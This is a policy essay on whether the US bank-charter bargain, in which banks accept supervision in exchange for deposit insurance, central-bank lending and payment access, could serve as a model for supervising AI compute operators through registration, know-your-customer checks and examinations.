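# Public benefits in exchange for supervision: what the bank charter suggests for compute operators

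## What banks receive, what they give up, and who runs large compute

The US federal government insures bank deposits, lends to banks that run short of cash and connects them to the national payment system. In return, federal and state officials can read banks' records, question their staff and tell them to change how they do business. Few other industries have such an arrangement, but a government could try something similar with compute operators, the companies that own or run large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), whether for their own models or for customers. These data centers hold the specialized chips needed to build and run the most capable AI models, so officials who want to know who is building such models, and how, have good reason to examine them.

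The banking arrangement starts with a charter, a government grant that lets a company do a certain kind of business and gives it powers and duties. *An Analysis of Bank Charters and Selected Policy Issues* (Scott, 2022) describes a bank charter as in effect a business license. Founders can get one from a state banking agency or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. The choice affects which federal agency will oversee the bank. The OCC oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, oversees state banks that join it as members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees state banks that don't. In September 2021, the OCC oversaw about a fifth of the country's 4,914 insured commercial banks and savings institutions, and these held about 65 percent of the assets.

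Scott writes that banks meet a range of regulatory standards and "in return" receive special treatment. This is the charter bargain, the view that a regulated firm accepts supervision in return for public privileges tied to its charter. A privilege here is a benefit that only government can give or allow, and that it could withhold. Whether banking law really works as an exchange is disputed, but the privileges clearly exist, and each works differently.

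### What a bank gets

Deposit insurance protects the customers of a bank that fails. The FDIC's brochure *Your Insured Deposits* gives the limit as $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank, per ownership category. Stocks, bonds, mutual funds and crypto assets are not covered, even if the customer bought them at the bank. WTOP's *What Is the FDIC?* (2026) gives the example of a customer with a single account of $255,000, who is insured for all but $5,000. If no other bank buys the failed one, the FDIC aims to send a check for the insured part within two business days. The remaining $5,000 becomes a claim on whatever the agency can recover by selling the bank's assets, which may take years.

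When a bank fails, the FDIC usually moves its accounts to a healthy bank instead of sending customers checks, and covers the cost from its Deposit Insurance Fund, according to the agency's *Resolutions Handbook*. Banks pay for most of that fund through quarterly premiums that rise with the risk they pose. Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work?* explains that the FDIC gets no appropriation from Congress but is backed by the full faith and credit of the US government. So banks pay for the routine losses, and what they receive from the public is mainly the guarantee behind the fund. That guarantee is worth a lot to them because customers who trust it have little reason to withdraw their money at the first bad rumor.

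Deposit insurance also has a limit, and about 39 percent of all bank deposits were uninsured at the end of March 2025. Much of that was money that businesses and other large organizations hold above the limit. A group of community banks now plans to offer private insurance for the excess. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, reports that skeptics point to the spotty history of such schemes. A private insurer can offer the same coverage as the FDIC, but it doesn't have the US government's backing if several banks fail at once.

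Central-bank lending deals with a different problem, a bank that has enough assets but not enough cash. Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of sound loans, owes its depositors $900 million and keeps $50 million in cash. Its customers then ask for $80 million in one day. The bank can't make its borrowers repay that quickly, and if it sells loans in a hurry it will get a poor price, perhaps poor enough to make it insolvent. Instead it pledges $40 million of its loans as collateral and borrows $30 million from the Federal Reserve through the discount window. It repays the money as its own borrowers pay their installments, and if it fails to repay, the Federal Reserve has the collateral.

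No bank has a right to this loan. In *Why Supervise Banks?*, a legal history and defense of bank oversight, Menand (2021) notes that the Federal Reserve can cut a bank off from cash advances for no reason.

The bank privilege least familiar to outsiders is direct access to the central bank's payment services. A bank gets this access through a master account, which is an account at one of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. When a bank's customer pays $1,000 to a plumber who uses another bank, the Federal Reserve can settle the payment by moving $1,000 from the first bank's master account to the second's. A payment company without a master account must go through a partner bank that has one, which tends to be slower and more expensive.

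A charter makes a firm eligible for a master account but doesn't guarantee one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026) describes how the central bank has sorted applicants since August 2022. Federally insured institutions get the least scrutiny. Uninsured institutions under federal banking supervision get more, and those with a charter but neither federal insurance nor federal supervision get the most. Between December 2022 and May 2026, only three applicants from the last tier received an account. About half of the applicants in that tier withdrew or were refused, and some have waited for years. Custodia, a Wyoming-chartered bank for crypto businesses, sued over its rejection and lost.

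Running the payment system gives the Federal Reserve no regulatory power over the firms that use it, so giving a firm an account does not by itself bring that firm under supervision. The Federal Reserve compensates by granting accounts most readily to firms that a federal agency already supervises.

The Federal Reserve has also begun to split up the privilege. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) proposed a "payment account", which Governor Christopher Waller calls a "skinny" master account. The holder could clear and settle payments but would earn no interest, could not borrow from the discount window and could not overdraw the account, even within the day. The Congressional Research Service puts the typical approval time under the proposal at 90 days. Another governor, Michael Barr, voted against it because he thought the safeguards against money laundering were too weak. *Fed's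 Waller Says 'Skinny' Master Account Plan Nearing Finish* (Hill, 2026) reports that Waller said in mid-November that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the plan within weeks. This is a useful precedent for anyone designing a comparable arrangement, because it means a government can grant part of a benefit and withhold the part that exposes it to loss.

### What a bank gives up

The duties fall under supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who can see non-public information and require changes at their discretion. Their main tool is examination, the direct inspection of a firm's records, staff, systems and premises.

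Before an ordinary commercial bank can open, its founders need a charter and the FDIC's approval for deposit insurance. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, summarize the timetable that the FDIC announced in August 2026. The agency aims to give conditional approval within 120 days of a proper application and final approval within the following 12 months. Just before the bank opens, the agency checks again that the applicant has met every condition. Menand's survey of the statutes shows that banks later need permission to take on new activities and that the agencies can veto their mergers.

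Once a bank is open, examiners can go through its books and records, put people under oath and subpoena witnesses. At the largest banks, they have desks in the building and work there every day.

Examiners summarize their findings in a rating called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each bank gets a rating on every component and one overall, none of which the public sees. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported that the industry had urged regulators to put sharper limits on downgrades and perhaps drop the management rating entirely. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which writes common standards for the agencies, announced a revision of CAMELS on 4 December 2026 and described it as the first comprehensive one in 30 years (FFIEC, 2026). The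 revision ties the ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition but keeps the basic structure.

When examiners want a bank to change something, they usually write a confidential letter known as a "matter requiring attention". The agencies can also order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its executives, halt its dividends and make it claw back bonuses. In the most severe cases, the FDIC can terminate a bank's deposit insurance and the OCC can revoke a national bank's charter. These last two sanctions take away a privilege. A supervisor who can withdraw something a firm can't do without has a threat that an ordinary inspector lacks.

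Scott notes that commercial banks and their parent companies also generally give up the right to engage in nonfinancial commerce. A similar restriction on compute operators could force Amazon, one of the largest, to choose between its compute business and its supermarket chain.

### How supervision differs from rules and penalties

Most agencies govern by writing rules and punishing those who break them. Supervision is a separate activity. If a bank has too many loans on office buildings, a rule-maker would propose a cap on such loans for every bank, take comments and settle on a number. An enforcement lawyer would wait until a bank exceeded the cap, then prove it and seek a fine. A supervisor would read the bank's loan files, see that the office owners are losing tenants and tell that bank to cut back, even though it has broken no rule.

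Menand describes bank supervision as iterative, ongoing and specific to the firm. He cites a 1992 opinion in which the federal appeals court in Washington found that the supervisory relationship "calls for adjustment, not adjudication" and that disputes very rarely end in formal action. He also cites a banking lawyer's testimony to the Senate that many industries are regulated but only banks are also supervised. That slightly overstates the difference, since nuclear regulators have long stationed inspectors at reactor sites, but it is close enough to the truth to explain why people use banking as a model.

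Supervision and enforcement overlap. In the preamble to their joint rule of August 2026, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, the OCC and FDIC acknowledge that examiners' findings sometimes supply the record for a later enforcement action. Bankers know this, even when the letter they receive is polite. Menand writes that the agencies seldom use their formal powers because those powers are so extensive.

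The same rule narrows examiners' discretion. The governing statute lets the agencies act against any "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Some courts relied on a description that John Horne, then a federal regulator of savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences included abnormal risk or loss. The new definition requires that the conduct has already materially harmed the bank, or is *likely* to materially harm its financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

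The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets a lower bar for a matter requiring attention. The agency can issue one if it could reasonably expect such harm or loss under foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has actually violated a banking law. For anything milder, examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it.

Supporters of the rule told the agencies that too many findings dealt with paperwork and other nonfinancial matters, and that private letters had replaced public rule-making. Opponents answered that examiners would catch problems later under the rule, and that written regulations had failed to keep up with what banks were doing before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies sided with the supporters, pointing to Silicon Valley Bank and others that failed in March 2023, when uninsured depositors withdrew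 their money from banks with serious financial weaknesses. The rule binds only the OCC and the FDIC, so it does not cover banks supervised by the Federal Reserve.

If a government applied the 2026 version of bank supervision to data centers, the standard would focus on risks to the firm's own solvency and the insurance fund. But the harms people fear from AI would mostly fall on outsiders. If a thief copied a dangerous model from a data center, the operator's finances might hardly change. Regulators may be able to use the methods of bank supervision, but they would need a new test for what counts as a problem.

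### Who runs large compute

Regulators have little doubt about whom to supervise at a bank, because one company holds the charter, the deposits, the customer records and usually the master account. In AI computing, different companies often hold the equivalents.

The big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing power to all kinds of customers, and some of them also train large AI models on the same infrastructure. Other AI developers, including Meta and xAI, have built sites mainly for their own models. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius buy AI chips in bulk, often with borrowed money, and rent them to developers and even to the larger clouds. Landlords such as Digital Realty and Equinix supply the building, cooling and electrical connection, and tenants bring their own machines. The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts vary considerably.

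| Kind of operator | Chips | Customer records | Power contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Owns most of them | Holds account, billing and usage records | Its own at sites it built, often the landlord's at sites it leases |
| AI developer with its own sites | Owns or leases them | Knows its own training runs and holds records on users of its models | Usually its own |
| Specialist AI cloud | Owns most of them | Holds account, billing and usage records | Often the landlord's |
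| Landlord | None | Knows its tenants and how much power they draw | Usually its own, with the cost passed on to tenants |

Even a company that holds the customer records may not know what a customer is doing. A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many, and for how long, but it doesn't normally read the customer's code or data. A developer on its own site knows what it is training. A data center landlord sees little beyond the electricity meter and the list of people with door passes.

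Several of these companies may operate at a single site. At a campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle took the lease and supplies the computing, and OpenAI runs its models there. An examiner would have to decide which company to ask about activity at the site, and each would give a different answer.

This matters because the benefit has to reach the party being supervised. Suppose a state offers a quicker grid connection to any data center that opens its customer records to inspectors. If a landlord holds the power contract, the landlord gets electricity sooner, but the tenant has the records and has promised nothing. The state could require the landlord to write the inspection duty into its leases, or it could find another benefit that goes directly to the company that owns the chips. Banking has a small version of the same problem. A payment company that works through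 a partner bank gets much of the use of a master account without holding one, and the central bank deals with the partner.

Applying the banking arrangement to these companies therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a government controls anything that the compute operators it needs to inspect would want badly enough to let examiners in. The second is whether it needs to offer anything at all, or could order the inspections and expect the order to hold up in court and outlast a change of administration.

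## Testing whether bank supervision really is an exchange

American banking history is a good test of whether banks accept supervision for the benefits or because the law requires it. Congress has changed the benefits and the duties several times, and for most of that history a bank could choose between federal and state terms.

### Three accounts

Under the charter bargain, banks accept supervision in return for privileges. A modern version treats the supervisor as an agent of the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC insures most deposits, which makes it in effect the main creditor of nearly every bank. A private lender with that much exposure would also ask to inspect the books and veto the riskier plans. If this account is right, we should expect banks to accept supervision when the benefits outweigh the burden and to leave when they don't.

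Menand thinks banks are special because they create money, which this view misses. When a bank lends a baker $50,000, it adds $50,000 to the baker's account, and the baker can spend it much like cash. His 2021 article puts US bank deposits at about $15 trillion, compared with $1.8 trillion in cash. He regards money creation as a state power, delegated to private firms as a franchise. On this account, examiners check work that banks do on the government's behalf. Deposit insurance keeps bank money as good as cash, and any favor to the bank is incidental. Any firm given the power to create money should therefore be supervised, whatever other benefits come with that power.

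It's also possible that supervision simply protects other people. A failing bank can hurt its depositors, its borrowers and other banks, and the right to sue an insolvent company isn't worth much, so officials need to step in early. Health inspectors enter restaurant kitchens for a similar reason, and nobody thinks the city owes the restaurant anything in return. Congress used this reasoning in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets a council of regulators put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could endanger the financial system. The company gets no bank charter or deposit insurance in exchange. In 2019, however, the council announced that it would avoid using this power and rely more on rules.

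Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, doubt that supervision has any single purpose. They consider Menand's account only partly right. Between 1945 and 1980, supervisors took on bank mergers, consumer protection and discrimination in lending, none of which has much to do with the money supply. They describe a "corporatist bargain" in which bankers manage everyday risk and the government keeps the residual risk, meaning the losses that banks can't absorb. This bargain is about who bears the losses, and they don't claim that each bank accepted supervision after weighing a list of privileges.

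Menand's best evidence against the insurance version of the charter bargain is that federal examiners started work in the 1860s, half a century before the Federal Reserve made its first loan and 70 years before federal deposit insurance. But banks received a different privilege in the 1860s, the right to issue national banknotes, so this timing doesn't rule out an exchange.

### Banknotes and the 10 percent tax

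In 1862 the United States had about 1,500 state banks, and Americans paid each other in thousands of different banknotes. The National Bank Act of 1863, which Congress revised the next year, offered a federal charter to anyone with enough capital who accepted its terms. A bank that deposited $100,000 of US government bonds with the Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the OCC, received $90,000 in national banknotes to lend. It earned interest on both the bonds and the loans, although the government took back part of the profit through a charge on the notes. In return, the bank had to keep reserves of 15 to 25 percent, stay out of real estate lending and open its books whenever the comptroller thought it necessary.

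Few banks applied for national charters at first, and most of those were small, according to *Dual Banking*, a 1960s study of the federal and state charter systems by the political scientist Redford. Then the comptroller ruled that a state bank could keep its name when it converted, as long as it added the word "national", and applications rose sharply. In March 1865 Congress added pressure by passing a 10 percent tax on state banknotes, to take effect the following year. A state bank that lent $1,000 in its own notes for a year at 7 percent would earn $70 and owe $100 in tax.

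Redford compiled the number of banks of each kind, with a warning that his sources don't always agree:

| Year | National banks | State banks | National share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 508 | 1,089 | 31.8% |
| 1865 | 1,513 | 349 | 81.3% |
| 1866 | 1,644 | 297 | 84.7% |
| 1880 | 2,095 | 620 | 77.2% |
| 1895 | 3,706 | 3,774 | 49.5% |
| 1916 | 7,608 | 15,450 | 33.0% |

By 1864, the offer had brought the national banks' share to less than a third. A year later their share was above 80 percent, though no bank had yet paid the tax. Some of the newcomers would have converted anyway, since the rush began before the tax passed. Others were probably new banks, because the number of national banks rose by 1,136 between 1864 and 1866 while the number of state banks fell by only 792. Nobody can say exactly how many banks joined because of the offer and how many because of the tax, but it looks as if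 the offer persuaded a minority and the threat of the tax moved most of the rest. Treasury Secretary Salmon Chase, who pushed the system through Congress, had expected the tax to "root out" the state banks.

Congress used a tax to make it unprofitable for state banks to refuse federal examiners, but never ordered them to accept one. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1869.

The pressure didn't last, because the tax applied to notes but not deposits. State banks learned to fund their lending with deposits, which Chase had not foreseen, and by 1895 they outnumbered national banks. National banks still had the right to issue notes, but a bank could now be profitable without it. Congress responded by easing the federal terms. In 1900 it cut the minimum capital for a national bank from $50,000 to $25,000, and it later let national banks make real estate loans and open branches. Critics called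 this a "competition in laxity" between the federal and state governments.

The debates of the 1860s support Menand's reading of what lawmakers intended. Senator John Sherman argued that a company that did not have to redeem its notes in gold had "practically the power to coin money", and that no nation could safely give that power away. But deposits then became the main form of bank money, while thousands of banks that created them stayed outside federal supervision. Menand regards this as a flaw that Congress tried to fix in 1913. His account therefore explains why officials wanted to supervise banks better than it explains which banks they managed to supervise.

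Officials at the time also gave more than one reason for supervision. In his annual report for 1892, Comptroller A. Barton Hepburn justified it by the government's duty to provide a currency, then added that the government had gone further and now sought to protect a bank's creditors from loss.

### Banks that wanted to be examined

All this assumes that examination is a burden, but Calomiris (2020) argues in *Value Creation From the National Bank Charter* that many bankers saw it as a benefit. He was a senior official at the OCC at the time, though he gave the views as his own.

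In the 1890s an examiner arrived without warning, took possession of the bank's assets, counted the cash and went through the loans. He wrote to other banks to confirm the balances the bank claimed to hold with them. The bank then had to publish its balance sheet in the local newspaper. Depositors could see how much cash and capital the bank had, and they knew that an outsider had checked the numbers. The bank's managers also learned whether their clerks were stealing. None of this depended on government aid, since the country had no central bank and no federal deposit insurance.

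The Panic of 1893 gave a rough test of how much depositors valued the examiner's word. Many solvent banks had to close, and the comptroller let a national bank reopen only if its examiner believed it could repay everyone. Calomiris and Mark Carlson found that a bank was more likely to reopen successfully if the comptroller spoke up for it in public, while speeches by bankers generally made no difference.

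Researchers have found that, about ten years later, many national bank presidents answered a survey by asking for longer examinations. Examiners outside the big cities earned a flat $20 per bank and paid their travel costs from that fee, which gave them an incentive to hurry. The presidents wanted examiners to receive a salary instead.

These bankers had already chosen the national system, so their answers are weak evidence about the thousands who chose state charters. Calomiris also acknowledges that the OCC didn't always enforce minor rules at small rural banks in the 1890s, possibly because those banks could easily switch to a state charter. Even so, the evidence is a good reason not to count every hour of examination as a burden.

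State deposit insurance also drew depositors away from national banks. In the early 20th century several states gave banks this privilege without the close supervision that should have come with it. The insured banks offered higher interest along with a promise of safety, and they made riskier loans. When farm prices fell after 1920, so many of them failed that the survivors, who paid for the insurance, couldn't cover the losses.

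Bank depositors had reason to care about an examiner's approval because their own money was at risk. For compute operators, the value of that approval would depend on whether customers care about what the examiner checks. A company that rents chips to train a valuable model may well pay more for a data center with proven security. It has less reason to pay for checks that protect strangers from misuse of the model.

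### Deposit insurance in 1933

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 required national banks to join the new central bank but let state banks choose. According to Calomiris (2020), in *The Evolution of Bank Chartering*, most state banks stayed out because they found the rules too onerous and could get at least some of the benefit of the discount window indirectly. A national bank that disliked the terms could also leave by switching to a state charter. Redford reports that 253 national banks with about $1.1 billion in assets did so between October 1923 and October 1926. In the last of those three years, only 29 state banks switched to national charters.

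During the Depression, 5,096 banks failed from 1930 to 1932, and 4,062 of them were outside the Federal Reserve. Congress responded in 1933 by creating the FDIC to insure deposits. Members of the Federal Reserve had to take part, and a state bank outside it could apply if it accepted federal examination. About nine in ten commercial banks had coverage when the insurance began on 1 January 1934.

As Redford points out, this gave the federal government a way to supervise state banks without requiring them to take national charters. It worked where voluntary membership in the Federal Reserve had failed. The share of banks with national charters rose only from 34.6 percent in 1930 to 35.9 percent in 1940, but most state banks now had a federal examiner.

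A state bank could legally refuse federal deposit insurance, but it would have had to explain to depositors, who had just watched thousands of banks fail, why a nearby bank had a guarantee and it didn't. Congress had used a tax in 1865 to make staying outside the federal system unattractive, whereas in 1933 much of the pressure came from depositors, because the guarantee protected them.

Bankers also had reason to fear harsher reforms. Eight professors at the University of Chicago wanted to stop banks from creating money, and Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, argued that the government would make a better banker than private business. Menand reads the 1933 law as a compromise with people who held such views. This makes it hard to treat the high take-up as a simple measure of how much banks valued insurance.

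State banks would accept only so much in exchange for insurance. Congress at first also required insured state banks to join the Federal Reserve by the middle of 1936, but it postponed the requirement and then repealed it in 1939. State banks were therefore insured and examined without bearing the costs of membership.

The reforms of the 1930s also gave supervisors penalties that they could use more often. Comptroller John Skelton Williams had complained in 1914 that for many offenses his only penalty was to sue for forfeiture of the bank's charter, which would hurt innocent depositors and shareholders. In 1933 Congress let the Federal Reserve remove officers who persisted in unsafe practices. The FDIC could stop insuring a bank, which was also drastic, but it did not have to wait for the bank to break a specific rule. A government that could punish a compute operator only by cutting off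 its electricity would face the same problem as Williams, because the operator's customers would lose service too.

### Leaving the Federal Reserve

The decades before 1980 come closest to a clean test of the charter bargain, because the benefits of Federal Reserve membership changed little while the cost rose. A member bank had to keep reserves that earned no interest. If it held $5 million in reserves when Treasury bills paid 10 percent, it gave up $500,000 a year. State rules often let a nonmember meet its reserve requirement with interest-earning assets, or with balances at a larger bank that cleared its checks in return.

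Members got the Federal Reserve's check clearing for free and could borrow from the discount window. For many smaller banks that wasn't worth the lost interest, and as interest rates rose in the 1970s more of them left. Member banks held about 80 percent of commercial bank deposits in 1970 and a little over 70 percent at the end of the decade. The Federal Reserve worried that it would lose control of the money supply as fewer deposits came under its reserve rules.

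Nearly all the banks that left kept their deposit insurance, so the FDIC still examined them, as did the states. They gave up a bundle of duties and benefits that was no longer worth having and kept the one that still was, as we would expect if supervision is an exchange.

Congress could have restored the exchange by letting the Federal Reserve pay interest on reserves, as the central bank had proposed, but it did not permit this until 2006. In 1980 it instead passed the Monetary Control Act, which applied reserve requirements to every institution that offered checking accounts, including savings institutions and credit unions. A bank could still leave the Federal Reserve, but leaving no longer freed it from the requirements. The act gave nonmembers several years to adjust.

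It also opened the discount window and the Federal Reserve's payment services to nonmembers, and required the central bank to charge everyone for the payment services. So Congress replaced a choice with a general duty, and at the same time made the main benefits available to all the firms it covered. The purpose fits Menand's account better than the other two, since Congress wanted control over money creation and applied the duty to the firms that took part in it. But the duty was to hold reserves, and the act largely kept the way the agencies divided up examination, so it doesn't prove that Congress could have imposed examiners as easily.

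### What the government asks for in a charter

If a charter is an exchange, the government might use it to ask for more than sound banking. Zaring's 2018 draft, *The Bank Charter and Its Would-Be Modernizers*, describes a split over this question. Some legal scholars wanted the government to grant charters sparingly and in return for commitments to public goals. Robert Hockett and Saule Omarova compared banks to franchisees and argued that the government, as franchisor, could direct credit toward public priorities. Morgan Ricks wanted to bar firms without a charter from creating money.

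The OCC, by contrast, began accepting charter applications from financial technology firms on 31 July 2018, including some that didn't take deposits. Its head, Joseph Otting, said this would give consumers and businesses more choice. State bank supervisors called the plan "a regulatory train wreck in the making", and two Democratic senators objected that it would weaken the separation of banking from commerce.

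Zaring then looked at how the OCC decided applications. The agency asked whether the founders had enough experience and capital and were likely to obey the law. Less openly, it also asked whether the business plan would work. It did not justify refusals by citing broader policy goals. Zaring found little sign that the OCC was striking the bargain that the scholars had described as open to the government.

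*Skinny Charters* (Zaring, 2025) adds modest quantitative evidence. Zaring ran plagiarism software on the OCC's recent licensing decisions and found that parts of them closely resembled one another, which suggests that the agency was following its own precedents. An applicant for a bank charter, much like someone signing a phone contract, can accept the standard terms or go elsewhere but has little room to negotiate.

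It has become easier for firms to offer financial services without a bank charter. Walmart sought a limited bank charter in Utah in the mid-2000s, failed to get deposit insurance and withdrew in 2007 after fierce opposition from banks. According to Zaring, it now has financial service centers in half its stores. Other nonbanks offer accounts or loans through a partner bank that in effect rents out its charter. Zaring proposes limited charters for such firms, such as one for companies that process payments but don't want to hold deposits. These charters are meant to bring the firms under supervision with fewer requirements and fewer benefits than a full bank charter.

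### Firms that ask and a gatekeeper that refuses

Custodia, a Wyoming crypto bank, wanted a Federal Reserve master account badly enough to ask for more supervision. It applied for the account in 2020, and in 2021 it applied for Federal Reserve membership, which would have put it under federal supervision. In January 2023 the Federal Reserve turned down both applications, citing the risks of Custodia's crypto business.

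Custodia's lawsuit relied on the 1980 act, which provides that the Federal Reserve's priced services "shall be available" to nonmember institutions. The bank argued that this gave any eligible institution a right to an account. In October 2025 the federal appeals court in Denver rejected the argument by two votes to one and held that the regional Reserve Banks may refuse eligible applicants.

The case shows that a privilege can be valuable enough for a firm to volunteer for oversight, and that the government can withhold the privilege, which an exchange requires. But the firms that apply are a biased sample. Custodia's business depended on direct access to dollar payments, and a firm that is content with a partner bank has no reason to apply. The case also doesn't make the exchange look attractive to firms, because Custodia waited more than two years for an answer and didn't get the access.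 A compute operator about to spend billions on a site would want to know much sooner whether compliance would earn it the benefit.

The Federal Reserve's proposed payment account could make refusals less common, because the central bank would have less to lose if the holder failed. The plan was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. If the final version admits firms that no federal agency supervises, the Federal Reserve will give them some of a bank's privileges without requiring federal examination in return. Limits on the account, rather than an examiner, would protect the central bank. A government could likewise limit the benefits it gives compute operators instead of examining them. That would reduce its own exposure, but it would learn nothing about what happens inside the data center.

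### What kept banks in the exchange

Across these episodes, banks accepted federal terms when they had no good substitute for the benefit and left when they found one. Deposits replaced banknotes, and clearing through a larger bank replaced membership in the Federal Reserve. Deposit insurance has lasted longer, partly because private insurers struggle to copy a federal guarantee and a bank needs it every day it stays open. A benefit a firm collects once, such as a building permit, gives the government much less to take away later.

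A firm's alternatives to accepting the benefit matter at least as much as the benefit's size. A compute operator that can build abroad or generate its own power is in a position like that of a state bank in the 1880s. The government can improve its offer, or it can make the alternative less useful, as Congress did in 1865 and 1980. Both measures worked mainly through compulsion, and they covered a whole class of firms, so no bank could gain an advantage over its competitors by staying out.

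Even then, Congress left the banks with something they wanted. National banks could issue notes after 1865, and nonmembers gained access to the discount window and payment services in 1980. So the main federal episodes in commercial banking include no clear case of intensive examination without a benefit. The protection account is therefore largely untested, though it fits AI best, because compute operators don't create money for the state and the people most at risk are outsiders. Better tests include governments' old visitorial power to inspect the corporations they create and the voluntary supervision that large investment banks accepted before the 2008 crisis.

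## Setting out what supervisors would ask of a compute operator

Supervisors should ask compute operators about customers, capacity and physical security, and ask developers about how their models behave. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips to build a model, and officials worry that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its safety tests found. The operator normally has only its rental records, but it can switch the chips off. A company that both develops models and operates compute would have to answer both sets of questions.

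So far, lawmakers have concentrated on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of US state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026, found four recurring measures for developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* describes a typical bill that the state's lawmakers have passed. It would require the largest AI firms to publish safety plans, summarize outside tests of their models each year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people may be in imminent danger. Such a law would require little of a company that only rents out chips.

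The table lists six demands that a government could make of operators, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Demand | Cost in money | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters and their capacity | Some paperwork | Secrecy about sites and expansion plans |
| Identify large customers and keep records | Compliance staff | Customers who want more privacy |
| Report large training runs and security incidents | Monitoring and legal advice | Customer confidence after a breach |
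| Open logs and premises to examiners | Staff time | Trade secrets, including customers' |
| Give examiners permanent access on site | Supervisory fees and more staff time | Privacy of internal decisions |
| Stop a workload when ordered | Lost rent and contract disputes | Control over its own service |

### Registration and customer checks

The US government has already tried registration. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. The order separately covered training runs (the long computations that produce a model) of more than 10^26 operations. A cluster with 40 percent of the registration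 capacity could complete a run of that size in about three months, even at a third of its peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Customer checks would take more work. Anti-money-laundering rules already require banks to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same duty for compute operators, but only for customers who use enough computing power to build a frontier model.

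Operators bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much computation each customer uses without reading its code or data. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but runs at 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that crossed it without completing the checks would lose access.

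The operator would collect each customer's proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the names, birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and owners. It would check these against government registers and ask what the customer wanted the chips for. Afterward it would look for use that didn't match the answer, such as a customer who said it would run an existing model but seemed to be training a new one. It would keep records of everyone it had served or refused. It would tell the government about high-risk customers, such as those whose source of money was unclear or who asked for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

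Egan and Heim expect the cost to be low because few customers would reach the threshold. They cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. But banks have to check millions of people, while an operator might check a few dozen companies, depending on where officials set the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, which covered only a handful of models in 2023. Many more developers now train at that scale, so the same threshold would cover many more of them. Egan and Heim wanted officials to review the threshold regularly, lowering it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power and raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

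The greater risk for operators is losing customers. Cloud companies market their services as private, and some offer "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to stop even the operator from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to work without access to that data, but they admit that this makes it hard to verify what customers say they are doing. They also warn that if the United States acts alone, the customers who care most about privacy may move to countries with fewer rules.

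Customers could also try to stay under the threshold. After banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people began splitting their deposits. A developer could divide a training run among four operators, so that each sees only a quarter of it. Heim and colleagues would have operators track both the total computing power a customer uses and how much it uses at one time, because even a quarter of a frontier run needs an unusual number of chips. Operators could also compare customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors share.

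### From reports to examinations

The 2023 order required American developers to report their large training runs, and the Commerce Department proposed that operators report those of foreign customers. Heim and colleagues suggest also using operators' records to check what domestic developers report. To protect confidentiality, an operator could contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and keep the rest of its usage data private.

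A security report could be more damaging for the operator. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can run the model on their own machines. The government would want to know quickly, but the operator would have to admit the breach before it understood what had happened, and the developer might sue.

Governments also need a way to check the reports. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks and investigations of operators, which they think would matter much more if operators were responsible for screening developers. An examiner could count the chips in a building and compare them with the register, or compare a customer's bills with electricity use and network traffic. These records are sensitive even if they contain none of the developer's code, because they could reveal when the developer began training its next model and how many chips it used.

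Examiners would find it harder to check which data a developer used, or whether it ran a required safety test, because they would normally need the developer's code. Heim and colleagues reject routine access to customers' code and data. They hope confidential computing will eventually let a developer prove one fact about a training run while keeping everything else hidden, but when they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

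Heim and colleagues also argue that governments may need to license operators, as some do with companies that run critical infrastructure. An operator chooses its customers and sets its own prices, so it isn't a neutral monitor. The conflict of interest is worst when the operator and developer are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Amazon does with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Both gain from faster AI development, so they have an incentive to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers. A company that broke the rules might lose its license or its access to advanced chips.

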